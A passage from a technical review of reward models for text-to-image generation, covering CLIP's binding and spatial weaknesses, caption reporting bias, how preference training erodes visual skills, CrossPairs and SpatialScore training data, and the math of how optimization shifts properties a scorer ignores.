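Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, explain how the pairing can be in both embeddings and still be missing from the score. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to a sum of two object vectors. This sum accounted for 75% to 92% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings and its embeddings of rendered animals. The vector for a red cube contains "red", "cube" and a part specific to that combination. Without that last part, swapping the two objects' colours would leave the sum unchanged, as in the proof. CLIP has no simple rule for producing this part. Its image and text encoders have each, in effect, memorized their own version, so the two don't match.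 Small models that the team trained from scratch learned a shared rule, in which colour and shape interact by multiplication, once the training data covered enough combinations, and they also handled new combinations correctly.

Lo's measurements support this. A caption's score can exceed that of its swapped version by at most the distance between their text vectors. In 18 text encoders, that distance was only 25% to 35% of the maximum possible given how close both captions were to a plain list of the same words. NegCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on captions with rearranged words, had the highest ratio. Current encoders have room for more binding, but ordinary contrastive training does little to reward it.

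ImageReward uses cross-attention, so it does not have to reduce the image and the prompt to one vector each before comparing them. It still performs at chance on positions, so removing the single-vector bottleneck is evidently not enough to make a scorer respond to left and right.

The bottleneck still limits CLIP. To get around this, Kang and colleagues kept the similarity of every word in the caption to every patch of the image, and trained a small network to read the resulting grid. Accuracy on WhatsUp's positions rose from 30.5% to 63.7% without any change to CLIP itself, where chance in their version of the test is 25%. The grid records where each patch lies in the image, and apparently little of that information is usable in CLIP's final vector.

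### What captions leave out

Models have few chances to learn relations and counts from captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied people's tendency to leave things out when they describe pictures, which linguists call reporting bias. Someone with a photograph of a cat and a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Adding "left of" would make the arrangement seem important and raise the question of whose left is meant. Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and the exact number rarely helps the reader. People also rarely mention what a picture doesn't contain.

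The researchers searched several training sets for words such as "right of", then checked 100 matches for each kind of information by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way". The table gives their estimates of the percentage of captions that express each kind. LAION-2B's captions come from the web, and COCO's come from paid annotators. The other two sets were used to train VLMs.

| Training data | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation |
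|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The scarcity of spatial relations in captions adds to the weakness of contrastive training. The encoder can learn the difference between left and right from a caption containing "left" only if that caption competes with one containing "right" about the same objects. If one caption in a thousand mentions a spatial relation, such pairs are even rarer. "A mug and a plate" is a correct caption whether the mug is on the left or the right, so training on it encourages the encoder to give both pictures similar vectors.

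CLIP models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% in a test with four spatial captions per image, where chance is 25%. On negation, they scored 11% to 16%, well below the same chance level. Each negation item offered four captions of the form "a photo of a shirt that is not red", and only the correct one named an attribute that the object lacked. A scorer that ignores "not" will rate that caption the worst match of the four.

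Larger models and more data improved counting slowly but didn't help with spatial relations. The best CLIP model chose the right number from 2 to 10 for 64% of images, against 11% by chance. Kamath and colleagues had shortened the captions to the form "3 light bulbs", so CLIP can't have relied only on familiar phrases such as "a set of six glasses". But the images came from LAION, which these models had trained on, so the result probably overstates how well they count. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024), which used hand-built test sets, concluded that CLIP models don't understand quantity well. Both results are consistent with the models having a rough sense of amount.

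These failures correlate with omission from captions, but the evidence that omission causes them is thinner. When the researchers asked people to caption 100 COCO images and explicitly told them to mention details such as counts and negations, 39% of captions contained a count and 52% a negation, compared with 23% and 2% under COCO's own instructions. They then fine-tuned the VLM LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. The model scored 54.4% on the counting test, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary data, so most of the errors remained.

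For negation, as for binding, CLIP already contains some of the information. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the text encoder's internal states, and it separated negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy. That alone is weak evidence, since the classifier could do this by detecting the word "no". But when they shifted the encoder's states in the direction the classifier had found, without fine-tuning CLIP, the top search result satisfied the whole query 54.3% of the time, up from 44.9%.

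### The end of a long prompt

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or word fragments. That is about three or four sentences, according to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026). PickScore and HPSv2 inherit this limit. If a system cuts the prompt at the limit, the text after the cut can't affect the score, whether or not the image follows it. The detailed image descriptions that people wrote for *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) averaged 1,279 CLIP tokens per image.

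Even within the limit, later text has less effect. *Long-CLIP* (2024) measured how often CLIP found the right image as captions got longer. Accuracy rose only slowly after 20 tokens, and the paper put CLIP's effective length at no more than 20. But long captions usually open with a summary, so later sentences may have less to add.

Lavoie and colleagues tested the effect of position separately from content by putting copies of "This is a photo." in front of a caption. The padding did not change the caption's meaning, but accuracy fell for all four encoders they tested, including CLIP. Even one or two copies caused a large drop for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two newer encoders related to CLIP.

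A longer window doesn't remove the bias. *Long-CLIP* extended the limit to 248 tokens by keeping the first 20 position codes and stretching the other 57 fourfold, as *β-CLIP* (2025) describes. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of the captions, the extended model's accuracy still fell by 9.7%. They attribute the drop to training captions that begin with a summary, which lets a model match most images from the first sentence alone. All these tests measure search with general-purpose encoders, so they show only indirectly how much a reward model's score depends on later text. In the prompt about stop signs and a giraffe, "white background" falls well within the first 20 tokens, so length would not explain why a scorer missed it.

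### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called LongAlign that deals with both long prompts and general appeal. They noticed that a CLIP-type scorer's text vectors all lean in a common direction. Let $V$ be the average text vector over many prompts, scaled to length 1. Each text vector then splits into a part along $V$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the score splits with it:

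$$r(x,c) = E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot E^{\perp}_{\mathrm{txt}}(c) \;+\; \eta_c\, E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot V, \qquad \eta_c = E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c)\cdot V$$

The second part depends on the prompt only through $\eta_c$, which was above 0.6 for PickScore. This is closely related to the earlier split of a score into general appeal $a(x)$ and fit with the prompt $m(x,c)$. Averaging such a scorer's output over prompts gives a fixed multiple of $E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot V$, so an image's general appeal is how far its vector points along $V$. For PickScore, the images furthest along $V$ had rich detail and orderly layouts, while those at the other end looked dull and had large blank areas. A white background therefore puts an image at a disadvantage whatever the prompt.

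Removing the common direction made the scorers better at matching text to images. In a test with 5,000 images and long captions, the share of cases in which PickScore ranked the right image first rose from 54.0% to 67.6%, and HPSv2's share rose from 42.3% to 67.9%. Untuned CLIP reached 85.8% with the same correction, so the common direction does not fully explain the gap between CLIP and the preference models.

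To get past the token limit, LongAlign encodes each sentence separately and averages the vectors. Simply applying this method to PickScore and HPSv2 made them much worse, but a new scorer trained on divided prompts reached 91.9% on the same test. In a ten-sentence prompt, however, each sentence contributes a tenth of the score, and no sentence's vector captures a relation between objects in different sentences. Liu, Du and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with complex dependencies remain a problem.

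They then used the scorer's gradient to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, multiplying the part along $V$ by 0.3 so that it wouldn't dominate. Without this step, images for different prompts began to look alike. The generator's VQAScore rose from 84.6 to 86.2 with ordinary training on long captions, and to about 87.2 with the reward added. Reweighting increases the prompt's influence, but it can't add information missing from the prompt-dependent part. For example, if that part is the same for three stop signs and four, reweighting won't create a difference between them.

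### Images with more than the prompt asked for

A prompt rarely mentions everything in a good picture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP or BLIP penalize the extra content. They approximate CLIP's score for image $v$ and text $t$ as

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\cdot\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

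where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text share, and $I(v|t)$ is what the image contains beyond the text. If the text holds 4 units and the image contains exactly those 4, the score is 1. Add 12 units of texture, atmosphere and background, and it falls to 0.5, though the image still shows everything in the prompt. The formula is an analogy, because nothing forces a cosine similarity to behave like this ratio.

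The measurements support this for some scorers. The team had a language model add detail to short prompts, generated images from both versions, and scored all the images against the short prompts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 for the richer images, the score from BLIP's matching head fell from 0.831 to 0.757, and ImageReward's fell from 0.955 to 0.914. The changes for HPSv2 (0.277 to 0.276) and PickScore (22.03 to 22.01) are too small to be strong evidence. In a separate comparison, PickScore scored the richer image higher than an image people had chosen in 75.4% of cases, but a newer generator had made the richer images, so they were probably better in other ways too. Preference training seems to offset most of the penalty.

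Ba and colleagues' own scorer, ICT, aims to measure only how much of the prompt an image contains, without deducting for anything else. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo against several scorers and tested each version on GenEval, with these results:

| Reward used in training | Overall | Counting | Position | Colour binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
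| HPSv2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| PickScore | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| ICT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A difference of 0.01 on one GenEval task corresponds to about one prompt. Training on ImageReward or HPSv2 barely changed counting and position scores, and positions were still wrong about three times in four. Training on PickScore lowered colour binding by enough to take seriously. Even ICT, also a fine-tuned CLIP model but designed to reward fidelity to the prompt, barely changed the counting score. Training collapsed when CLIP itself was the reward. Liu, Du and colleagues offer a likely reason for such failures: CLIP's training doesn't give the direction $V$ a meaning such as "good picture", so following it doesn't steer a generator toward any particular goal.

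### What a vision-language model changes

A VLM processes the words of the prompt and the patches of the image in one network, so it doesn't have to compress each into a single vector before comparing them. Its text window usually holds thousands of tokens. The 77-token cut-off and the geometric argument therefore don't apply to VLM-based scorers such as HPSv3, UnifiedReward and VQAScore. The penalty for extra content should also shrink when the score is based on whether the image shows the prompt, as in VQAScore, because the answer can still be yes if the image shows more.

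The training data matters as much as the model's design. Kamath and colleagues also ran their tests on VLMs from 2023 and 2024, measuring accuracy in percent.

| Model | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, best result on each test | 30.6 | 64.1 | 15.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 |
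| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B had no single-vector bottleneck, yet it was only somewhat better than CLIP on spatial relations and was worse at counting. Molmo, whose training captions mention counts almost three times as often, was much better at counting. Qwen2-VL, the model on which HPSv3 builds, was nearly perfect on spatial relations, but every model tested struggled with negation. Newer VLMs may well do better, but a scorer built on one of the tested models could still give a high score to an image of a shirt covered in logos when the prompt asked for no logos.

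## How preference training adds to the problem, and training pairs that reduce it

A VLM has many of the visual skills that CLIP lacks, but can lose some of them when developers train it on preferences. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM they describe as its starting point. As in VQAScore, the VLM's score was its probability of answering "Yes". On Winoground, the VLM was right 83.4% of the time and HPSv3 66.9%. HPSv3 also did worse on six of the seven other shared-image tests, by 8 points (CV-Bench's counts) to 24 points (swapped attributes). But it agreed with ImageReward's annotators more often, 66.8% of the time compared with 56.6% for the VLM.

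This before-and-after comparison is only approximate, because Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues' own training runs give cleaner evidence. They trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller VLM, on ImageReward's preference pairs alone. Preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while average accuracy on the eight shared-image tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Accuracy fell most on WhatsUp's positions, from 91.2% to 73.2%, and hardly changed on counting. A second VLM, SmolVLM2-2.2B, fell from 76.1% to 69.4% on average and also lost most on positions, relations and swapped attributes.

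### What an ordinary preference pair teaches

Su and colleagues' explanation uses the split of a score into the image's general appeal, $a(x)$, and its fit with the prompt, $m(x,c)$. Write $\Delta a$ and $\Delta m$ for the preferred image's lead in each part. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\Delta a+\Delta m)$, and a training step moves the scorer's parameters $\phi$ in the direction

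$$\sigma\big(-(\Delta a+\Delta m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi\,\Delta a+\nabla_\phi\,\Delta m\big)$$

where $\nabla_\phi$ marks the change in parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The factor in front shrinks as the scorer becomes more confident of the label, whether that confidence comes from appeal or from fit.

Suppose people chose an image with four stop signs over one with three, and the scorer already puts the chosen image 3 points ahead for its looks but gives it no lead for the count. The factor is about 0.05. If the two images had been equally attractive, it would have been 0.5, and the pair would have trained the scorer about ten times as strongly on the count. If people instead chose the attractive image with three signs, the step would wrongly raise the scorer's rating of how well that image fits "four stop signs" relative to the correct one. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large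 Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) similarly separates a text response's match with the prompt's intention from features that don't depend on the context.

Su and colleagues offer the derivation as intuition and did not measure how often looks alone predict the label. Wu and colleagues had measured something similar by running the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, which never receives the prompt, on the choices in their own dataset. It predicted 76.8% of them, compared with 74.0% for ImageReward, 65.1% for CLIP and 83.3% for HPSv2, which they had trained on that dataset. The test images came from nine generators of very uneven quality, plus some photographs, so looks were probably an unusually good guide to the choices. On ImageReward's pairs, the same predictor was right only 57.4% of the time. Looks, at least as this predictor scores them, seem to be a weaker shortcut there, but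 training on those pairs still made both VLMs worse at the visual tests.

HPSv3's training data may encourage the shortcut more. Ma and colleagues collected 57,759 photographs from the top 10% by aesthetic score in each category, had VLMs caption them, and used the captions as prompts for generators. When such a photograph is paired with a generated image, it is likely to be both more attractive and a closer match to the prompt, which was written from it, so either quality would explain the label. Of the pairs their annotators judged, the team also kept only those with a confidence above 95% for training, which probably removed many close calls decided by a detail.

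Ordinary pairs also cannot correct a scorer's bias toward particular captions. Both images in a pair have the same prompt, so adding an amount $h(c)$ that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves the training loss unchanged. A scorer could therefore come to favour captions containing "left" over captions containing "right", whatever the picture. This would lower accuracy on shared-image tests, where the captions differ, but would not change which of several images scores highest for one prompt. Some of the measured decline in visual skill could thus be harmless to a generator.

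### Attempts to prevent the loss

Su and colleagues first tried changing less of the model. In their standard setup, they trained the last nine layers of Qwen3-2B's language model, about a third of its parameters, and a new output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. They left the vision encoder unchanged. To change less, they either trained only the last four layers or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. These methods preserved slightly more visual skill, though none came near the original VLM, and they lost some preference accuracy.

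Overfitting doesn't seem to explain the loss, because early checkpoints did worse on the visual tests than later ones. Su and colleagues take this as a sign of forgetting. The new output layer may also be partly responsible. It starts from random values and learns only from preference pairs, so it may not learn to use all the information in the VLM's internal state. The VLM could still represent where each object is without this affecting the score, much as CLIP's embeddings record colour pairings that its score doesn't reflect.

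Next, they averaged the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\mathrm{base}}+\lambda\,\phi_{\mathrm{ft}}$$

In other settings, such mixtures have combined the strengths of both models. Here, the unmerged fine-tuned model ($\lambda=1$) had the highest preference accuracy. Visual accuracy was lower than a linear interpolation between the two models' results, especially at small values of $\lambda$. The merged models used the fine-tuned model's output layer, which may be badly suited to weights close to the original ones.

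Su and colleagues also tried training without a new output layer, using preference pairs but keeping the probability of "Yes" as the score. Visual accuracy stayed near the original VLM's at first and declined only mildly, which supports the idea that the output layer accounts for part of the loss. But preference accuracy was about 2 points lower than with the output layer. One reason may be that two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula can't predict any choice with more than 73% confidence. They consider the method a weak candidate for learning preferences. But preference training had raised Qwen3-2B's preference accuracy by 11 points, and a developer who cares about positions might reasonably give up 2 of them.

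### Training with two captions for one image

The team's own solution, CrossPairs, leaves the training method alone and adds different data. It uses the format of the shared-image test, in which the image's appeal cancels. With $c_w$ for the correct caption and $c_l$ for the wrong one, the training step becomes

$$\sigma(-\Delta m)\,\nabla_\phi\,\Delta m, \qquad \Delta m = m(x,c_w)-m(x,c_l)$$

Unless the wording gives the answer away, the scorer has to use the content of the picture.

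Two papers from 2023 used related ideas. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues trained a scorer on people's judgements of whether generated images were good or bad matches for prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds. For each good image, they also generated altered prompts by rule, such as "green dog" in place of "red dog", and trained the scorer to pick out the original. This made the scorer better at predicting people's judgements, including on prompts it hadn't been trained on. *Filter & Align* trained a scorer to select training data, using the Bradley–Terry loss on people's rankings of eight to ten captions per image.

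Su and colleagues made 37,444 shared-image pairs from existing datasets, with no new annotation. For CLEVR's rendered shapes and ColorSwap's generated images, the wrong caption swaps attributes. For photographs from SpatialSense and VSR, it reverses a relation, such as from "above" to "under". For photographs from TallyQA, the count is off by one. They mixed these with 119,765 preference pairs from ImageReward, so the new pairs made up 24% of the total. The table shows accuracy in percent for the original VLM and for scorers trained without and with the new pairs.

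| Test | Qwen3-2B | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward preferences | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, added | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp, positions | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, counts | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
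| CountBench | 82.8 | 82.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of the eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |

The new pairs don't reduce preference accuracy, and they bring the visual average almost back to its original level. That average slightly overstates the recovery because it includes counting, which preference training hadn't damaged and the new pairs raised well above the original VLM's level. On the six other tests, preference training lowered the average from 90.0% to 80.9%, and CrossPairs raised it to 86.8%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. SmolVLM2 recovered from 69.4% to 73.6%, also short of its original 76.1%.

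Accuracy on CV-Bench's relations fell further with the new pairs, from 78.9% to 74.5%, even though more than 16,000 of the pairs were about spatial relations. The source data is probably the cause, because the team also trained the VLM in a more conventional way, to answer questions from the same datasets in words, and it scored only marginally above 74.5% on this test. SpatialSense and VSR may describe relations in ways that conflict with CV-Bench's captions. With SmolVLM2, however, the same pairs raised accuracy on CV-Bench's relations from 55.5% to 62.9%, so the decline may be specific to one model.

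The question-answering version averaged 82.2% on the visual tests and 65.2% on preferences, so more than half of the improvement over preference pairs alone came from adding data about counts, colours and positions, whatever its format. The pair format helped most on WhatsUp, where it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 92.2%. These results fit Su and colleagues' explanation but don't establish it, because training on counts should improve counting whether or not good looks had caused the earlier losses.

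The gain on MJ-Bench shows that the new pairs did more than remove prompt-only preferences, because both images in each benchmark pair have the same prompt and any $h(c)$ cancels. Removing those preferences may still have been their main effect, which would raise scores on a shared-image test without affecting a generator. The overall gain of 5.6 points amounts to about 40 of the 724 alignment pairs. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 75.0% on spatial relations and from 61.0% to 65.7% on objects.

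Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, found that adding caption pairs helped much less with judging generated images. They labelled their pairs automatically. Given two captions for an image, they generated a new picture from each and preferred the caption whose picture looked more like the original. Given two images for a prompt, they preferred the one whose machine-written caption was closer to the prompt. On GenAI-Bench, where people rated how well generated images match their prompts, a scorer trained only on image pairs agreed with the ratings 55.2% of the time, and adding caption pairs raised this to 55.5%. For judging detailed captions, the combination did clearly better, at 60.5% compared with 51.7%. The captions came from 11 captioning models and differed in many ways, including length and detail. Captions with one deliberate error may be more useful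 for teaching a scorer to check relations and counts.

### Effects on generators

CrossPairs improved Su and colleagues' scorer but made only a small difference in best-of-n selection. Across four generators, the version without CrossPairs chose correct images only marginally less often, and not at every number of candidates. With SmolVLM2 as the base, the images chosen from 50 FLUX.1-Schnell candidates were correct 73.7% of the time with CrossPairs and 72.1% without. The question-answering version did as well as the CrossPairs version up to 16 candidates and was about 1 point behind at 50.

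In Su and colleagues' results with SD-Turbo, their scorer's lead over the next-best scorer exceeds two standard deviations only from 30 candidates onward. They report that it does so from 16, but the lead there is 1.5 points and the standard deviation is 1.2. They estimated random variation by drawing 200 subsets from the same 50 images per prompt, which understates the variation at large $n$ because the subsets increasingly overlap and are identical at 50.

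Reinforcement learning produced a far larger difference. The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, which were not written to test counting or positions. With the scorer trained on preference pairs alone, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With the CrossPairs scorer, which had the same preference accuracy, it rose to 61.5%. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with CrossPairs and did not improve without them.

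The 61.5% is less impressive as an absolute score. Su and colleagues ran the generator with only 10 denoising steps and without guidance, a standard technique for strengthening the prompt's influence, and they note that this produces poor images. The Flow-GRPO team had measured 63% for the same generator before any training, so much of the gain may only restore quality that normal settings would have provided. Comparing the two scorers is still informative because both training runs used the same settings. Su and colleagues estimate random variation for selection but not for these runs, though a difference of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

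The trained generators also did better on another benchmark. On 900 prompts from T2I-CompBench, the CrossPairs version of Stable Diffusion had a higher average score than the versions trained with other reward models. It led most clearly on positions and numbers, and was about level with the best of the others on colours. The images don't seem to have become less attractive. The LAION predictor's average score for Stable Diffusion's images was 6.42 with either version of the scorer, and for SANA's it was 6.41 with the new pairs and 6.50 without.

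### Pairs of images with altered layouts

Another way to reduce the influence of looks is to still pair one prompt with two images, but make the images similar in quality. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, built more than 80,000 such pairs to train a scorer called SpatialScore. They had GPT-5 write prompts describing several objects and their positions, such as a stove with a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right. GPT-5 then changed one or more of the positions, for example by swapping the pan and the kettle. One of three strong image generators, chosen at random for each pair, drew both versions. Both images are then paired with the original prompt, which the image made from the altered prompt no longer matches.

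The two images are never equally attractive, but appeal should no longer predict which one is correct. People reviewed each pair and discarded it if the first image broke any part of the prompt's layout or if the second didn't show the intended change. The second image could still contain other mistakes. A scorer might use some of these as clues, which would make the task easier than detecting a single misplaced object.

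Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pairs with LoRA and tested it on 365 other pairs made in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the correct image.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 46.3 |
| ImageReward | 47.9 |
| PickScore | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.2 |
| VQAScore | 60.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.5 |
| HPSv3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4 |
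| GPT-5 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 |
| SpatialScore | 95.8 |

SpatialScore beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by only two or three pairs, so the models are about level. SpatialScore also had an advantage over the other models on this test, because the test pairs closely resemble its training pairs. Its main benefit is lower cost, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every image and Tang and colleagues found the large commercial models too expensive for that.

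HPSv3 did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this test, although Su and colleagues had found it much worse on photographs with altered captions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the VLM, which had to choose between two images shown together, while HPSv3 scored each separately. But both images have the same prompt, so a preference for certain wordings can't affect the result. This is some evidence that preference training harms image ranking less than the shared-image tests suggest.

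Tang and colleagues then used SpatialScore to train the generator FLUX.1-dev. For each prompt, they generated 24 images and trained on the six highest-scoring and six lowest-scoring ones. The generator's average SpatialScore rose from 2.18 to 7.81, which mainly shows that the optimization worked. Independent benchmarks showed smaller gains. On the spatial part of DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts, the score rose from 0.871 to 0.932. A stronger generator, Qwen-Image, improved from 0.920 to 0.958 after similar training. The table shows FLUX.1-dev's results on GenEval.

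| GenEval task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Counting | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Colours | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Position | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Attribute binding | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.78 |

### Errors that the pairs do not contain

Counting improved as much as position in Tang and colleagues' experiment, by 18 points, even though the altered prompts changed positions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that training on one kind of error helps with others, because the pairs cover more than position. The prompts often include numbers, as in "three framed photos" or "two lanterns", and one of the published examples swaps the colours of the two lanterns. The instructions built into the scorer also mention the size and colour of objects. A generator also has to draw every object in a layout to get the layout right.

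Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, since FLUX.1-dev had no earlier training of this kind. Tang and colleagues compared SpatialScore with a reward based on GenEval's checks, but they didn't train the same generator on an ordinary preference scorer such as HPSv3. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in counting depends on the spatial pairs. The paper also describes gains in all five of DPG-Bench's categories, but its results show a decline from 89.5 to 86.4 in the one labelled "Other".

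CrossPairs gives somewhat better evidence of transfer, because the team compared scorers with and without the new pairs. Accuracy on MJ-Bench's action pairs, which the new captions didn't target, rose by 6.9 points, or about eight pairs out of 115. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's added objects also recovered, from 93.7% to 97.5%, with no training captions of that type. The original VLM got 98.2% of these right, so the new pairs may simply have led the scorer to use an ability the VLM already had. Counting is different because the original VLM was poor at it. Counting improved with more than 10,000 counting pairs, and the experiment doesn't show that pairs about colours or positions would have had the same effect.

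Removing one source at a time from the mix would test this directly. If counting still improved without TallyQA, developers would not need to anticipate every kind of error. Su and colleagues report no such experiment. They also do not establish what fraction of the mix should be shared-image pairs, because their proportions reflect the dataset sizes.

Neither CrossPairs nor SpatialScore trains specifically on backgrounds or styles. A scorer trained on either could learn to judge whether an image has four stop signs to the left of a giraffe, but still give little weight to the white background. Lee and colleagues' altered prompts covered backgrounds, and similar pairs would be easy to make from photographs by changing "white background" to "black background" in the caption.

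## What optimization does to a property the scorer ignores

Suppose a developer trains an image generator against a scorer that gives no weight to the number of stop signs. As training goes on, the count may become less accurate, stay about as accurate, or improve, depending on whether images with the right count happen to score higher or lower for unrelated reasons.

### The ideal result of training

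In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. For a single prompt and a starting generator $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the best possible distribution is

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big]$$

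Each image's starting probability gets multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and dividing by $Z_\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that no other distribution does as well. For any distribution $p$, the training objective equals

$$\beta \log Z_\lambda - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\lambda)$$

The first term is the same for every $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $p_\lambda$ coincide.

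With $\beta = 0.5$, an image that scores 1 point higher than another becomes about 7.4 times as common relative to it. Two images with equal scores keep their relative frequency, however strong the optimization.

Now let $g(x)$ be 1 if an image has the right count and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is the share of correct images. A slight increase in $\lambda$ changes each image's probability according to how far its score lies above or below the current average:

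$$\frac{d\,p_\lambda(x)}{d\lambda} = p_\lambda(x)\big(r(x) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\big)$$

Multiplying by $g(x)$ and adding up over all images gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(g, r)$$

The share of correct images changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and score. If correct and wrong images have the same average score, the covariance is zero and the generator gets the count right about as often as before, which is neglect. If correct images score lower on average, it gets the count right less often, which is degradation. If they score higher, perhaps because poorly finished images also tend to have the wrong count, it gets the count right more often, although nobody optimized for it.

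For a yes-or-no property, the covariance is the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong images, multiplied by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the current share of correct images. $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when half the images are correct and about 0.02 when 2% are. A property that the generator almost never gets right therefore changes slowly at first, even if the scorer rewards it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this result for any measurable property of a language model's answers. They also give an exact expression for the total change:

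$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z_\lambda}$$

The exponential gives the highest scores more weight as optimization gets stronger, so equal average scores at the start don't guarantee neglect later. Suppose half of a generator's images have the right count and all of these score 1, while the wrong ones score 0 or 2 equally often. The covariance starts at zero, but at $\lambda = 1$ the share of correct images has fallen from 50% to 39%, because the wrong images that score 2 gain more than the ones that score 0 lose. Only independence between the property and the score guarantees neglect at every strength.

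Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule. If no two scores tie, the change in the share of correct images is

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

where $U(x)$ is the share of the starting generator's images that score no higher than $x$. As $n$ grows, the result depends on fewer and fewer images at the top of the ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose half of a generator's images are attractive and half are plain. The scorer gives attractive images 1 and plain ones 0, regardless of how many objects they show. The object count is right in 40% of the attractive images and 60% of the plain ones, so it is right in 50% of all the images.

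With four candidates, the chance that at least one is attractive is $1 - (1/2)^4 = 15/16$. The selected image is then correct with probability

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.40 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.60 = 0.4125$$

Selection with a scorer that ignores counts has lowered accuracy from 50% to 41.25%. The table shows how the result changes if attractiveness and count are independent, or if the percentages are reversed.

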